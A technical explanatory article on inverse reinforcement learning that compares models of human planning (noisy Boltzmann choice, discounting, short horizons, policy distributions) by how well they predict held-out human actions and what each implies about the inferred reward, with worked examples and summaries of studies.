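# Which models of human planning best predict held-out human behavior, and what each implies about the inferred reward

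## How a planner model links behavior to reward, and how held-out prediction tests it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they did. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 2000. By then, economists had spent more than a decade on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that they have converged on very similar mathematics.

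Behavior alone doesn't show what a person values. A driver who takes the slow road may like the scenery, may not know that the motorway exists, or may have missed the turning, and each explanation implies something different about what the driver values. To choose between them, we have to assume a planner model, which is a rule for how people turn what they want into actions. The usual model assumes that people plan perfectly but make random errors when they act. One way to compare it with its several rivals is to test how well each predicts human actions that were not used to fit it.

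### From reward to action

IRL usually describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. For example, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), 52 participants played a game in which they had 30 seconds to get a figure across a road with traffic. The state is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next. In this game, it is a list of 113 numbers that changes with the vehicles and crosswalks. The actions are moving up, down, left or right, and doing nothing. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state, which could be high for making progress and very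 low for stepping in front of a car.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An observer can estimate a policy by watching for long enough, but cannot watch a reward. To connect the two, most planner models start from the long-run value of an action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings now, plus the best value available from wherever it leads, averaged over the places it might lead and shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A perfect planner takes the action with the highest Q every time. People do not, so the standard model, Boltzmann rationality, turns values into probabilities:

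π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably a person chooses the better action. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same exponential form from a different assumption. In the economists' version, the person always picks the best action, but the observer cannot see some of what makes it best, so the choices only look random.

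A planner model, also called a "planner" or "behavioural model", is a function that takes in a reward and returns a policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science, and they conclude that every practical model will be wrong to some degree.

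Most of the candidates fall into five families.

- **Noisy rationality** keeps the optimal values above and puts all human error into β.
- **Short-horizon models** stop adding up reward after a set number of steps, so that anything further off counts for nothing or enters only as a rough estimate.
- **Time-inconsistent models** replace the exponential discount γ^d for a reward d steps away with a curve such as the hyperbola 1/(1 + kd), under which people make plans that they later abandon, either naively or with the foresight to plan around it.
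- **False-belief models** leave the planning intact but swap the true transition probabilities for the person's own internal dynamics model, meaning what the person believes their actions will do.
- **Limited-computation models** give the planner a budget of search or reasoning, and errors come from what the budget did not reach.

Several of these models change one equation. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) start from the formula for Q and soften the maximum to model noise, distort P to model false beliefs, stop the calculation after h rounds to model a short horizon, or change how value shrinks with delay to model hyperbolic discounting.

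### Fitting reward and planner to the same actions

Write θ for the parameters of the reward, for instance the weight on progress and the weight on collisions. Write φ for the parameters of the planner, such as β, γ or the horizon. Given records of several people i at times t, the likelihood is the probability that the model gives to everything they did:

L(θ, φ) = Π π(a_it | s_it; θ, φ)

The product runs over all people and all times. To fit the model, a modeler searches for the θ and φ that maximize this product. A Bayesian version keeps a distribution over θ and φ instead of a single best estimate. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) compute one joint posterior over a person's utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of discounting from the same short sequence of moves. With data from many people, a modeler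 can also share some parameters across everyone and fit others to each person. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) gives everyone a common reward and each person their own rationality parameters.

θ and φ appear in the formula only together, inside π, so both must be inferred from one set of actions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward and halving the inverse temperature β leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged, so modelers often fix either the reward scale or β. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) sets β to one for this reason.

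Behavior also leaves the reward undetermined in ways that matter more. With 100 states and five actions, a policy has 400 free numbers, since the five probabilities in each state must add up to one. An unrestricted reward has 500, and beliefs and discounting add more unknowns. In an extreme case given by Rawat and Rust, the standard model reproduces the observed behavior perfectly if the reward of each action equals the logarithm of how often people choose it. That reward only restates the behavior, and it can give wrong predictions once the transition probabilities change. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that behavior alone cannot separate reward from planner, even with a preference for simple explanations.

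### Scoring predictions

A model that fits its own training data well may only have memorized it, so the usual test is to score it on actions kept out of the fit. The main score is the held-out negative log-likelihood (NLL), which some papers call cross-entropy:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln π(a_n | s_n)

Each of the N held-out actions is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did, and these scores are averaged. A lower average is better. The score is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.61 for 0.01.

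A negative log-likelihood (NLL) should be compared with the score for random guessing. A model that assigns equal probability to five actions scores ln 5 = 1.609 whatever the person does, while one that does so for two actions scores ln 2 = 0.693. An NLL of 0.7 is therefore much better than chance with five actions but slightly worse than chance with two, so scores from different tasks can't be compared directly.

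Top-1 accuracy is the share of held-out actions that match the model's most probable action. Unlike NLL, it ignores how confident the model was. Suppose two models of a five-action game both predict the right action 80% of the time. The first gives its top action probability 0.8 and each of the others 0.05, so its NLL is 0.78. The second gives its top action 0.999 and each of the others 0.00025. Each miss then has a loss of 8.29, and the model's NLL is 1.66, which is worse than the 1.61 it would get by giving all five actions equal probability. This difference matters for reward inference because the likelihood is built from these probabilities.

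Beating a uniform guess is also easy when one action dominates. If people press the same key 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time, a predictor that doesn't use the state can get 60% accuracy and an NLL of 1.23. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, encountered this problem with human play of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. A predictor they built from random policies, with no information about the reward, at first seemed to rival behavior cloning, which learns to predict actions from states by supervised learning and also uses no reward. When they dropped the "stay" actions from the test, the random-policy predictor did poorly. Their own model matched behavior cloning on cross-entropy over the remaining actions but was slightly less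 accurate, so the ranking can depend on the measure.

The meaning of a held-out score depends on what was held out. Holding out single actions tests whether a model can predict what a person does next from what they have already done. Laidlaw and Dragan predict each move from the same player's earlier moves, which favors models that pick up personal habits. Holding out whole episodes tests predictions about the same people in new situations, as when Kim and colleagues set aside 8 of the 40 maps that all their participants played. Holding out people tests whether the fitted parameters describe anyone outside the sample. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on human choices from 160 psychology experiments, using 90% of the participants for training and 10% for the test. It averaged an NLL of 0.44, against 0.56 for cognitive models built for each task. Holding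 out environments is the hardest test, since the rules change. On a gambling task with three options, after training on similar tasks with two, the language model scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98, not far below the 1.10 of a uniform guess. This test is also the most relevant to reward inference, because a correct reward should still predict behavior in a new environment, while a mere redescription of old behavior should fail.

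### Three discounters who look the same

Suppose a person chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of R after three steps, and takes each half the time. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, an even split means that the two options have equal value, so the discounted value of R must be 1. Models that assume different discounting can therefore fit these choices perfectly but give different values of R.

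With no discounting, R = 1. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.5, three steps shrink the later reward to an eighth, so R = 8. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, the factor is 1/(1 + 3), so R = 4. All three models give each option a probability of 0.5 and score 0.693 per choice, so holding out more choices of the same kind would not tell them apart.

Now shorten the delay to one step. The later reward is worth 1 to the person who does not discount, 8 × 0.5 = 4 to the exponential discounter and 4/2 = 2 to the hyperbolic one. The predictions come apart:

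| Planner model | Inferred R | Probability of taking 1 now | NLL if the person waits | NLL if the person takes 1 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

If the person waits, the exponential model scores best by a wide margin, but one choice is weak evidence. Suppose the person faces the new choice 100 times and waits 73 times. The average NLL is then 0.58 for the hyperbolic model, 0.69 for no discounting and 0.86 for the exponential model, which correctly predicts that waiting is more likely but gives it far too high a probability. Both discounting models have a top-1 accuracy of 73%.

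A version of the initial tie also arises in decisions over many periods. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that, for any assumed discount factors, including a present bias, exactly one utility function reproduces the observed choice probabilities once the utility of one reference action is set to zero. The proof works backward from the last period, where there is no future to consider, so the choice probabilities determine the utilities directly. One period earlier, the analyst computes the value of the future under the assumed discounting and subtracts it, which leaves the utility for that period. Repeating this step back to the first period always yields a utility function, whether or not the assumed discounting is right.

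Varying the delay is the natural remedy because it changes what happens later without changing the present payoff. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that this kind of variation narrows down an exponential discount factor, but sometimes to a few values rather than one.

### Known rewards and learned rewards

The other remedy is a known-reward test, in which the task fixes what counts as success and only the planner model is fitted. Overcooked is one example, because the game sets the value of a delivered soup. Rawat and Rust describe another from professional tennis. If a server wants only to win the game, the choice of where to serve reveals what the server believes about the odds. The weak point is the assumption that the server wants only to win. A player who is bored or enjoys risky shots will look like a bad planner,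 because only the planner model can be adjusted to account for the discrepancy.

A learned-reward test fits both the reward and the planner model to the same behavior. Kim and colleagues do this with their road-crossing game, inferring the reward from how people play even though the game has an official score. This is closer to the situations where IRL would be useful, which have no official score. The results are also harder to interpret, because a flexible reward can compensate for a poor planner model's mistakes, and a gain in prediction may come from either the reward or the planner model.

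Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, first estimate what people believe about a game's controls from tasks with known rewards, then hold those beliefs fixed while inferring rewards on new tasks. Several sets of beliefs can fit equally well even when the rewards are known, so they use more than one training task. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, also try learning the planner and reward together from the start. The data then fit a person who maximizes a reward and one who minimizes its negative equally well, and they have to begin with a planner already trained to be near-optimal.

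Neither kind of test checks an inferred human reward against the true one, because the true one is unknown. Chan and colleagues therefore use simulated people, whose rewards they set. Simulations can show whether a method recovers the right reward from a given kind of planner, but they aren't evidence that humans plan that way.

In the discounting example, knowing the reward makes it easier to detect a wrong planner model. Suppose the person is the hyperbolic discounter, with R = 4 and k = 1, and the analyst adjusts γ to fit an exponential model. If the experimenter has announced that R is 4, the exponential model needs γ = 0.63 to match the even split at three steps. It then predicts that the person takes the immediate reward 18% of the time at a delay of one step, when the true rate is 27%, so two delays are enough to show that the model is wrong. If R is unknown, the exponential model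 can match both delays exactly, with γ = 0.71 and R = 2.83, and detecting the error takes a third delay. At six steps, the exponential model predicts 66% and the hyperbolic model 61%, a difference that would take several hundred choices to detect reliably.

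## Noisy rationality: the Boltzmann model and errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model is the usual default in IRL, so it is the baseline for other models. Researchers use the name for two different formulas, which give the same predictions for a single choice but can give different ones for a sequence of choices.

### Two formulas under one name

The first formula is the softmax over optimal values from the previous section. It assumes that a person values each action as if every later action will be perfect, and then makes a noisy choice. The second formula puts the noise on whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. When every action has a certain outcome, the probability of a trajectory τ is

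p(τ) ∝ exp(β Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t))

where the sum is the total discounted reward along the way. This is the maximum-entropy model, the most random distribution that still earns a given average reward. Its best-known use is in predicting the routes that drivers take.

The two formulas can give different predictions. Suppose a hallway leads to a room on the left with one exit and a room on the right with three, and every exit is worth 1. With β = 1 and no discounting, the first formula gives each room a probability of one half, since the best exit in each is worth 1. The second formula gives each of the four trajectories a probability of one quarter, since their rewards are equal, so the person goes right three times out of four.

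The choice of formula also affects the inferred reward. Suppose people split evenly between the rooms and the left exit is worth 1. Under the first formula, the best exit on the right must also be worth 1. Under the second, if the three exits on the right are equally good, each is worth only −0.10, because having three adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the room's value. The second formula's predictions therefore depend on how the modeler describes the world. For example, if every exit is worth 1 and the room on the right has a single wide doorway, counting that doorway as three exits raises the room's predicted share of people from one half to three quarters.

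When outcomes are uncertain, a person can't pick a trajectory in advance, so the second formula has to work step by step. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the equations, which with β written in are

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The policy is then π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Long-run value is calculated in the ordinary way, except that a "soft" maximum replaces the maximum. With β = 1, the soft maximum for three exits worth 1 each is 1 + ln 3 = 2.10, which is why the room on the right looks better.

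*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the two as separate standard models, but many papers call either one "Boltzmann-rational". The main experiments in this section use the second.

There are also arguments for the exponential form itself. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from satisficing, or settling for something good enough. They assume only that the person's average reward is within some distance ε of the best, and take the most random distribution that meets this condition. The result is a Boltzmann distribution, with a smaller β for a larger ε. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another derivation, in which a person starts out indifferent between actions and has a limited amount of energy, set by β, for finding out which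 ones are good. Neither argument settles whether the options are single actions, trajectories or whole policies, which matters a great deal for prediction.

### What β measures

Multiplying both equations by β gives

βV(s) = ln Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

βQ(s, a) = βr(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) βV(s′)

If we treat βV and βQ as the unknowns, β appears only in the product βr. The policy depends only on βQ − βV, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. The same is true of the first formula, because doubling every reward doubles every optimal value.

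One person's behavior therefore can't show whether that person is careful or has a lot at stake. An estimate of β is meaningful only if the reward has a fixed scale. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek et al., 2022) fixes the scale by treating each reward function as a vector of length 1. If a modeler instead assumes that several people share a reward, the ratio of their βs is identifiable. For example, if one person picks the better of two options 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time, the second person's β is about twice the first's.

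*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward only up to two kinds of change, even when β is known. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. In effect, it adds a bonus on entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. The other moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

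### Habits and independent errors

Both formulas treat a person's errors as independent. Given the current state, earlier actions have no bearing on the next one:

p(a_t | s_1, a_1, …, s_t) = π(a_t | s_t)

The reward and β together fix a single policy, and the model draws every action afresh from it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* illustrates the problem with a commuter who can take route A, B or C. B is the shortest, but the commuter has taken A on each of the last four days. Suppose the Boltzmann model gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.7 and C 0.1. If the reward is known, the model still gives A 0.2 on the fifth day, although most observers would predict A.

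If the reward is unknown, the same assumption makes a habit look like a strong preference. Suppose the commuter either wants the shortest route and takes route A with probability 0.2, or likes route A and takes it with probability 0.7. Each day on route A multiplies the odds that the commuter likes it by 3.5, so four days multiply them by about 150. But if the commuter chose a route once and then stuck to it, the four days contain only one decision, and the odds should go up by a factor of only 3.5.

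Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the Boltzmann formula to policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected discounted reward from following policy π. Policies with higher J(π) are more likely, but the model assumes that each person has one policy and keeps it. To predict the next action, the model starts with these probabilities, raises the weight of policies that fit what the person has done so far, and averages the predictions of all policies using the new weights.

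In the commuter's case, suppose there are only three policies, each of which takes its favorite route 90% of the time and each of the other two routes 5% of the time. The starting weights are 0.2 for the policy that favors A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. On the first day, the model gives route A a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, about the same as the Boltzmann model. After one trip on A, the weight of the policy that favors A rises to 0.82 and the predicted probability of A to 0.75. After four trips on A, the predicted probability is 0.90.

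With real policies, what a person does in one state can also inform predictions about other states. How much it does so depends on both the formula and which policies the modeler considers before taking reward into account. Laidlaw and Dragan control the second factor with a parameter α. At low α, most policies nearly always take the same action in the same state, so past behavior predicts later behavior well, while at high α most policies are close to random. The assumption that people repeat themselves therefore depends partly on α.

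There are far too many policies to list, so a neural network generates them. It takes in the state and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and each list gives a different policy. Training favors policies that earn high rewards while keeping them diverse. A second network learns to predict the next action from everything before it in the episode. It trains on one episode from each of 50,000 sampled policies, and neither network uses human data.

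### Predicting people in Overcooked

The human test used recordings that Micah Carroll and colleagues had collected of pairs playing Overcooked. Laidlaw and Dragan used three kitchen layouts and assumed the players wanted what the game rewards. An episode lasts about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. At each step, the models had to predict the next action from the episode so far.

In all three layouts, neither the Boltzmann model nor a "self-play" model, which had learned to play well with a copy of itself, did better than random. The policy distribution came close to behavior cloning, which had trained on other people's games in the same layout. Laidlaw and Dragan plot the cross-entropies as bars and don't list the values, but a uniform guess among the game's six actions would score 1.79. For each layout, they also show a recurring situation in which the player makes the same poor move every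 time. The policy distribution learns to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model keeps predicting a different one.

The sample is small because its tens of thousands of actions come from few pairs of players. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which uses the same dataset, counts 19 trials in the Cramped Room layout, 18 in Coordination Ring and 12 in Forced Coordination, including training trials.

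The Boltzmann model was also at a disadvantage because Laidlaw and Dragan didn't fit β to the players. They set it to 10, the lowest value at which the simulated player still earned a reasonable score. A fitted β should predict at least about as well as random guessing, since β = 0 is a uniform guess. But a much lower β would describe players who deliver hardly any soup. This suggests no single β can match both how varied people's actions are and how well they play. The model's errors came partly from the large number of "stay" actions, which it did not predict. It did better when the test left them out, but still worse than the policy distribution and behavior cloning.

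The policy distribution had another advantage, since it could adapt to the players during the episode and the Boltzmann model could not. Some of the other models in the paper help to separate the effect of adapting from that of knowing the reward:

| Model | Uses the reward | Trains on other people's games | Adapts during the episode | Prediction of human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | Yes | No | No | No better than random; improves without "stay" |
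| Self-play | Yes | No | No | No better than random |
| Behavior cloning | No | Yes | No | Good |
| Random policies, updated online | No | No | Yes | Good at first sight; poor without "stay" |
| Behavior cloning from scratch during the episode | No | No | Yes | Generally worse than ordinary cloning |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | Yes | No | Yes | Close to ordinary cloning |

Neither adapting to the player nor knowing the reward was enough on its own. The comparison lacks a Boltzmann model that adapts in a simpler way, such as by giving extra weight to the player's last action in the same state. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the distribution over policies and how much any personal adjustment would have achieved. The results do favor the assumption that people are consistent, since the best predictions in every layout came with α at 0.2 rather than 1.

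Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to work with each model of human play. Partners trained with the policy distribution consistently did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, but giving them a memory of the other player's actions made little difference, perhaps because such partners are hard to train. These tests paired the partners with a clone of human players instead of real people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such clones with the original recordings in three layouts and found that the clones did not cover the full range of human play.

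All of this took the reward as given. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behavior when the reward is known cannot infer the correct reward from behavior, and they expect the policy distribution to do better. They left testing this to future work, and nobody appears to have published a test since. One obstacle is the computation required. The distribution over policies depends on the reward, so a direct search over rewards would have to recompute or approximate the distribution for each candidate.

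### Newer tests on human data

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Five people built houses from an on-screen blueprint over 18 episodes, and a human assistant helped in half of the episodes. The reward was +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one. To approximate the Boltzmann model, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. They also tested AlphaZero, a second reward-based model, which plans by searching ahead; behavior cloning; and piKL, which searches for reward but stays close to the cloned policy.

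| Model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House complete after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Boltzmann | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Behavior cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% |

The game has a little over 20,000 possible actions, so a uniform guess would score about 9.9. The approximate Boltzmann model did worse, so it often put high probability on the wrong actions. A house can be built in many equally good orders, and the trained network may have settled on one of them, whereas an exact Boltzmann model would spread its probability across them. The comparison also favors cloning, which learned from the human recordings, unlike the two reward-based models. Still, the reward-based models built about three times as much as people did in the first three minutes, so they also overestimated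 how well people play.

The same study offers evidence against independent errors. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the cloned model's memory, its cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13, and when they instead removed the previous action from its input, it rose to 2.40. People's past actions therefore helped to predict their next one, even when the model's input included the current state and the goal. This doesn't necessarily mean that people repeated mistakes, because past actions can also indicate how skilled a player is or which wall they are halfway through building.

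Noisy-choice models do much better in simple gambling tasks. *CogJev* (2026) tested models on the Horizon task, in which people repeatedly choose between two options with uncertain payoffs. A Rescorla-Wagner model keeps a running estimate of what each option pays and typically turns the estimates into choices with a softmax. Fitted to 25 participants, it scored 0.400 (lower is better) on 6,720 choices by six others, compared with 0.693 for a uniform guess. The best of seven open AI models scored 0.408, although it earned more reward when playing the task itself.

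In that task, people choose noisily based on what they have learned so far, which may differ from the true payoffs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality does not itself model learning or exploration. It therefore applies the softmax to the person's current estimate of the reward and assumes that this estimate approaches the true reward over time. An early bad choice is then weaker evidence of what the person wants than a late one.

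How well the model fits can also depend on what people have been told. People might compare two pieces of behavior by the reward each one collects, or by how far each falls short of the best possible behavior. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), teaching participants one of these rules moved their preferences toward it. The paper reports cross-entropy over a range of noise settings, and also accuracy with the noise removed, because the likelihood assumes Boltzmann noise.

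### A different β for each situation

People are more reliable in some situations than in others, and a single β ignores this. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* replaces it with a function of the state, which gives

p(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) r(s))

where the sum runs over the states in the trajectory. A driver might have a high β on an empty road and a low one at a busy roundabout.

The model uses β(s) and r(s) only as a product, so for one person it makes exactly the same predictions as an ordinary Boltzmann model with the reward β(s)r(s). Being clumsy at roundabouts therefore looks the same as not caring what happens there. The paper addresses this by observing several people with the same reward but different strengths, so that whatever they have in common is the reward. This works only if the reward and β have some structure, such as depending on a few features of the state. If both can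 take any value in every state, we can halve everyone's β at roundabouts, double the reward there and get the same behavior.

The paper's only result comes from a small simulated grid, where the method recovered the parameters of an agent that followed the model exactly. Its author planned to test the model on Overcooked games played by 88 people but did not run the experiments. The model also still assumes that errors are independent. It can represent a player who makes more mistakes near the stove, but observing one mistake does not raise the predicted probability of the same mistake happening again.

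### How fitting β changes the learned reward

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian IRL methods still require the designer to choose β. Ghosal and colleagues studied the effect of fitting it instead. Their task is a ten-by-ten grid of colored tiles, where the reward assigns a value to each of four colors. In a calibration phase, the person acts under four known rewards, and the method finds the β that best explains the results. It then uses that β to infer an unknown reward from five further pieces of feedback, which can be demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or decisions about when to stop a robot. The score is regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses by pursuing the inferred one.

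When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, fitting β worked almost as well as knowing it. Assuming the default β = 1 did much worse when the person was noisier than that, but only slightly worse when the person was more reliable. Assuming too high a β does more harm because it leaves little room for mistakes. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by 1, that choice has a probability of at most exp(−β) under the true reward. This is 0.37 for β = 1 but 0.00005 for β = 10, so with a high β the method favors a reward that makes the mistake look sensible over the true one.

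Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that underestimating β is safe when the person chooses perfectly, but it doesn't hold in general. It claims that the true reward then has the highest likelihood for any assumed β. Suppose that red tiles are worth 0.8 and blue tiles 0.6, and that the person correctly picks red. A reward of 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue has the same length as a vector but makes that choice more likely, because the gap is larger. The evidence for erring on the low side therefore comes from simulations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also found, in simulated grids, that a slight underestimate was better than an overestimate. The advice depends on the measure, though, because in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations underestimating β barely affected regret but made the estimated reward values less accurate.

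Calibration requires people to act on known rewards, which is not always possible. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, infer β and the reward together from the same demonstrations. They simulated people steering a robot through zones with different rules, again with the scale of the reward fixed. Assuming a wrong β led to about 100 times more regret than inferring both. This is close to a worst case, because they chose the wrong β from a different level of expertise. Their method also had the true reward and β among its candidates, and its regret was about six times larger without them.

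Real people are not Boltzmann-rational, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β reduced regret when the simulated people gave too little weight to the future or focused on the most intense moments. When they had both biases, regret was 0.37 using the default β, 0.11 using a fitted β and 0.05 using the correct model of the biases. Fitting β did not help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. In the most extreme of these cases, no combination of β and reward produced behavior close to theirs.

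Ghosal and colleagues ran a user study with seven participants. Because a person's true reward is unknown, the researchers assigned rewards. The screen showed what each color was worth, and participants tried to score well. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps per second and having the figure keep sliding in the same direction if the player did not press a key in time. They fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth, then repeated this so that each reward was inferred once.

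Fitting β gave lower regret than using the default β when learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The benefit was clearest when the method could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). With the default β, the method gives demonstrations too much weight and keeps requesting them, while a fitted β leads it to request more comparisons. The averages cover 35 trials from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. The study didn't test whether a fitted β predicts people's next actions better.

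The same question arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's choices between two outputs. The probability that a person prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))), and developers normally use one β for all comparisons. Changing that β would only rescale the reward that best fits the data. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β to offset cognitive bias, in effect weighting each choice by how well it is likely to reflect what people want. If two outputs start with equal rewards, halving β for their comparison halves its initial effect on the learned reward. Varying β between comparisons can therefore change how the learned reward ranks outputs.

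## Short planning horizons when the reward is known: maze search and laboratory planning tasks

Short-horizon models attribute human error to planning, whereas the Boltzmann model attributes it to the final choice. Boltzmann errors are random, but a short horizon consistently biases choices toward early rewards and away from early penalties. This bias is easy to mistake for a preference, so it helps to start with tasks where the reward is known.

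### Two rooms and a hidden exit

In *Approximate planning in spatial search*, Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked people to find the exit of a maze in as few steps as possible. People saw the maze from above, but black tiles covered parts of it, and the exit was equally likely to be under any of them. The black tiles formed "rooms", and a whole room became visible at once when the person got a line of sight into it. A plan was therefore an order in which to look into the rooms.

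With full planning, the expected cost of looking into room i next is

C(i) = s_i + p_i e_i + (1 − p_i) min C(j)

Here s_i is the number of steps to the point where room i becomes visible, p_i is the probability that the exit is in that room, and e_i is the average number of further steps to the exit if it is there. The minimum is over the rooms j that the person could look into after room i. The probability of choosing room i is proportional to exp(−βC(i)), so this is a Boltzmann model with costs in place of rewards.

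Suppose a person stands in a corridor. Room A is 2 steps away and has 1 of the 5 hidden tiles. Room B is 5 steps away in the other direction and has the other 4, so the rooms are 7 steps apart. If we ignore steps inside the rooms, going to A first takes 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6 steps on average, and going to B first takes 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.4, so a full planner goes to B first.

The simplest way to limit this person's foresight is to stop the search at a fixed depth. If they look only one room ahead, they compare 2 steps with 5 and go to A, but if they look two rooms ahead, they do the whole calculation and go to B.

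Another way is to let the search stop at random. If there is a 30% chance that the person stops thinking after the first room, the person goes to A 30% of the time and to B the other 70%.

The third way, which Kryven and colleagues use, is to multiply future costs by a discount factor:

C(i) = s_i + p_i e_i + γ(1 − p_i) min C(j)

The discounted walking distance is now 2 + 5.6γ for going to A first and 5 + 1.4γ for going to B first, so the choice switches to A when γ falls below about 0.71. The discount applies once per room, regardless of how far apart the rooms are.

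Random stopping is closely related to discounting because a person who has a 70% chance of considering a future cost gives it an average weight of 0.7. Modelers often use this average because it is much easier to compute, but it can predict different choices. With γ = 0.7, the discounted cost is 5.92 for going to A first and 5.98 for going to B first. A discounter who makes no random errors therefore always goes to A first, while a person who stops at random does so only 30% of the time.

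A cut-off differs from discounting most clearly when a large reward is far away. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 at the first step and another gives a reward of R at the fifth. A person with a three-step horizon takes the first path however large R is. A person who instead discounts by a factor of 0.7 per step takes the second once R exceeds about 4.2. Within the horizon, a reward's timing matters only to the person who discounts. As Kim and colleagues note formally, a cut-off gives no weight to rewards beyond a certain step, which no exponential discount does.

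Suppose an observer who assumes full foresight watches the person go to A first. One such choice could be a random error, but if the person makes it repeatedly, the observer has to conclude either that the person thinks the chance of finding the exit in A is above 2/7, or 29%, when it is really 20%, or that the person likes entering A. Entering A would have to be worth more than 1.5 steps to make up for the 1.2 extra steps, because a person who went to B first would still enter A 20% of the time. Either explanation fits the choice, but each makes wrong predictions elsewhere. For example, someone who likes A that much would sometimes go out of their way to enter it with the exit already in view, which a merely shortsighted person would not do.

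### What the maze experiments found

Kryven and colleagues compared discounting with several other departures from full planning. One was probability weighting, which replaces each probability p in the cost formula with

w(p) = exp(−|ln p|^b)

When b is below 1, small probabilities seem larger than they are and large ones seem smaller. Another model assumed that people misjudge how many tiles they see, and that their errors grow as they put less effort into counting. The researchers also combined these models with discounting, and they tested Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only a sample of the possible plans. They also tested one-step rules that involve no planning, such as going to the nearest room, going to the largest, or trading off distance against size.

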